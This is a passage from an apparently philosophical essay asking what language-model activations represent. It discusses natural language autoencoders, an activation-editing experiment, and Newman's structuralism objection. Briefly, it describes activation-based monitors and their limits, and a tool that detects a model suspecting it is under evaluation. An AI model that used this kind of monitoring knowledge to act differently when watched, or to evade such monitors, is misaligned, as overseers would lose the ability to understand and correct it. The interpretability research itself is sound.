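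Suppose the model tells the user that Neptune is not beyond Uranus, while a state that meets all four requirements marks "Neptune is beyond Uranus" as true. This would favour the log that lists a true belief and a goal of pleasing the user. The wrong answer wouldn't show that the model never uses the state. Researchers could test whether it does by editing the state and then asking where Neptune is, without expressing an opinion themselves.

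### Translating activations into text

Researchers using a probe find only what they thought to look for. Newer tools produce words instead. Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved version of the lens was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

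In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) object that researchers can train an activation oracle only on cases where they already know what the activations contain. Their method avoids this by using two language models. The translator writes a description of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce *h* from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

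To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

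This result might mean only that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't replaced "even" with "odd".

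The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable. Deleting a true statement from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to identify individual errors.

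These checks rely on comparing a description with the text, which anyone can do. Nobody can directly check a description against what the model believes, so the researchers varied the circumstances to test whether the tool could detect a model's suspicion that it was being evaluated. Descriptions mentioned evaluation more often during tests than during ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. This supports using the descriptions as a rough measure of suspicion, but not as a word-for-word record of it.

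In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic wants such tools. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about how they reached an answer. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

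### What the translator's own words mean

The training goal requires only that the reconstructor can recover the activation from the translator's text, which need not be true or even in English. Suppose the translator wrote "Mars" wherever it now writes "Neptune", and vice versa, and the reconstructor read the names with the same swap. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the descriptions would name the wrong planet.

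The way the translator was trained makes this unlikely. Before the main training, the researchers trained the translator and the reconstructor on another Claude model's summaries of texts, and a penalty later kept the translator's wording from drifting too far. The translator's word "Neptune" therefore comes from people's use of the name, by way of the training texts and the summaries. If Koch is right about the outputs of language models, the word refers to the planet here too.

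Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two models were using a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the models had only swapped the names of the planets, replacing "Neptune" with "the eighth planet from the Sun" would have produced the wrong reconstruction. A code that swapped everything people say about Neptune with everything they say about Mars would survive a paraphrase, but anyone who compared the descriptions with the original texts would quickly notice it.

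However, the word in the description can refer to Neptune without the activation doing so. The translator learned its style from summaries, so it tends to describe an activation by the subject and format of a text. If the researchers had first trained it on statements about the things the texts discuss, it might have written "Neptune is cold" instead of "a passage about Neptune", and the reconstructor might have done equally well. We therefore can't tell from the translator's wording whether an activation is about the planet or about texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, says that activations encode Claude's thoughts. The experiments support the more modest claim that the descriptions contain information about the activations and that some of this information affects what the model does.

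### Whether structure can fix reference

Some researchers hope that the relations among a system's states alone determine what the states stand for. The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection to this idea in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern formed by the relations among things, but not what those relations are. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of members has a given structure. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs (or of longer lists), so we can always choose pairs that form the required pattern. If Russell were right, science would tell us hardly anything about the world except how many things are in it.

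The objection is much weaker if we aren't free to choose the relation. Suppose a network has four states, A, B, C and D, and we want to match them with Earth, Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune. The table lists invented distances between the states and the gaps between the planets' average distances from the Sun, rounded to the nearest AU.

| Distance | Planets | States |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Earth and Jupiter | B and D |
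| 11 | Uranus and Neptune | A and C |
| 14 | Jupiter and Uranus | A and D |
| 18 | Earth and Uranus | A and B |
| 25 | Jupiter and Neptune | C and D |
| 29 | Earth and Neptune | B and C |

There are 24 ways to match the states with the planets, but only one fits exactly. State A is 11, 14 and 18 away from the other states, and Uranus is the same distances from the other planets. By the same reasoning, B goes with Earth, C with Neptune and D with Jupiter. We can measure how badly a match fits by adding up the differences between the six distances among the states and the corresponding distances among the planets. The correct match scores 0, the next best scores 16, and the one that swaps Uranus and Neptune scores 44.

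Newman could still reply that we assumed the gap between orbits is the right relation. Let the "crossed gap" between two planets be the gap we get after exchanging Uranus and Neptune. The crossed gap between Earth and Uranus is 29, and between Earth and Neptune it is 18. If we use crossed gaps, A goes with Neptune and C with Uranus, and the fit is perfect again. Putnam's twisted interpretations depend on the same freedom to choose the relation.

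Something other than structure therefore has to favour ordinary gaps. Lewis would say they are more natural than crossed gaps. A causal theorist would point out that astronomers measured the ordinary gaps and wrote about them, so those gaps affected the training texts. A follower of Shea would ask which relation explains why the network succeeds. These are good reasons, but each comes from a theory that uses more than structure to fix content.

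Experiments have shown that the structure inside real networks is irregular enough to allow matches of this kind. In the work behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, researchers give two models the same inputs and check whether pairs of inputs that are similar for one model are also similar for the other, as Landau and Keren explain. The researchers therefore know from the start which state in one model corresponds to which in the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's vectors into another's without this information, using no examples of the same text in both. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched the representations of image models with those of language models. They used only the distances within each set, as in the example with four planets, and found the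 correct match for many sets of categories without any captions.

These results count against the idea that the relations among a network's states would fit almost any assignment equally well. But the researchers chose the measure of distance, and the models had learned from pictures and texts that people made in the same world. Structure alone also cannot distinguish the planets from texts about them. Four encyclopedia articles about the planets might resemble one another in much the same pattern as the planets do, and the network's states would then match the articles just as well.

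An experiment with GPT-3 illustrates what else is needed. Researchers showed the model grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After a few examples, it could also answer for directions the examples hadn't covered, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the answers no longer matched the ordinary use of "left" and "right". The relations among the direction words fitted several orientations, and the examples determined which one applied.

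### What would count against each content

The table lists a result that would count against each of the four candidate contents of the Neptune pattern.

| Proposed content | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The word "Neptune" | The pattern appears for descriptions that don't use the name, and editing it changes answers about orbits and moons, not just how often the word occurs |
| The planet and the god | An edit to the pattern changes what the model does with facts about one of them but never the other |
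| Texts about the planet | Training preserved the pattern because it helped the model find the planet, including when the texts were wrong |
| The planet | The pattern helps only to predict what people write, including their mistakes, and makes no difference when the model has to find the planet |

Researchers already have some evidence of the kind in the first row. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate parts of the network determined the words used in each language. If the Neptune pattern behaved this way, it would be hard to argue that it represents an English name.

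The last two rows are less decisive because they assume that a state's content depends on what the state is useful for. A follower of Evans could accept that the pattern helps only with predicting text and still hold that it represents the planet, since the planet is the main source of the information in those texts. So an experiment can refute a claim about what a pattern represents only when combined with a theory of content. It can show that a pattern fails one theory's conditions and meets another's, but the failure will not matter to a philosopher who rejects the first theory.

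Some of the relevant facts lie outside the network. If externalism is right and two identical networks can represent different planets, every probe, edit and translation would give the same result on both networks. To find out which planet each network represents, researchers would have to trace its training texts back to the people who wrote them and the planet those people had observed.
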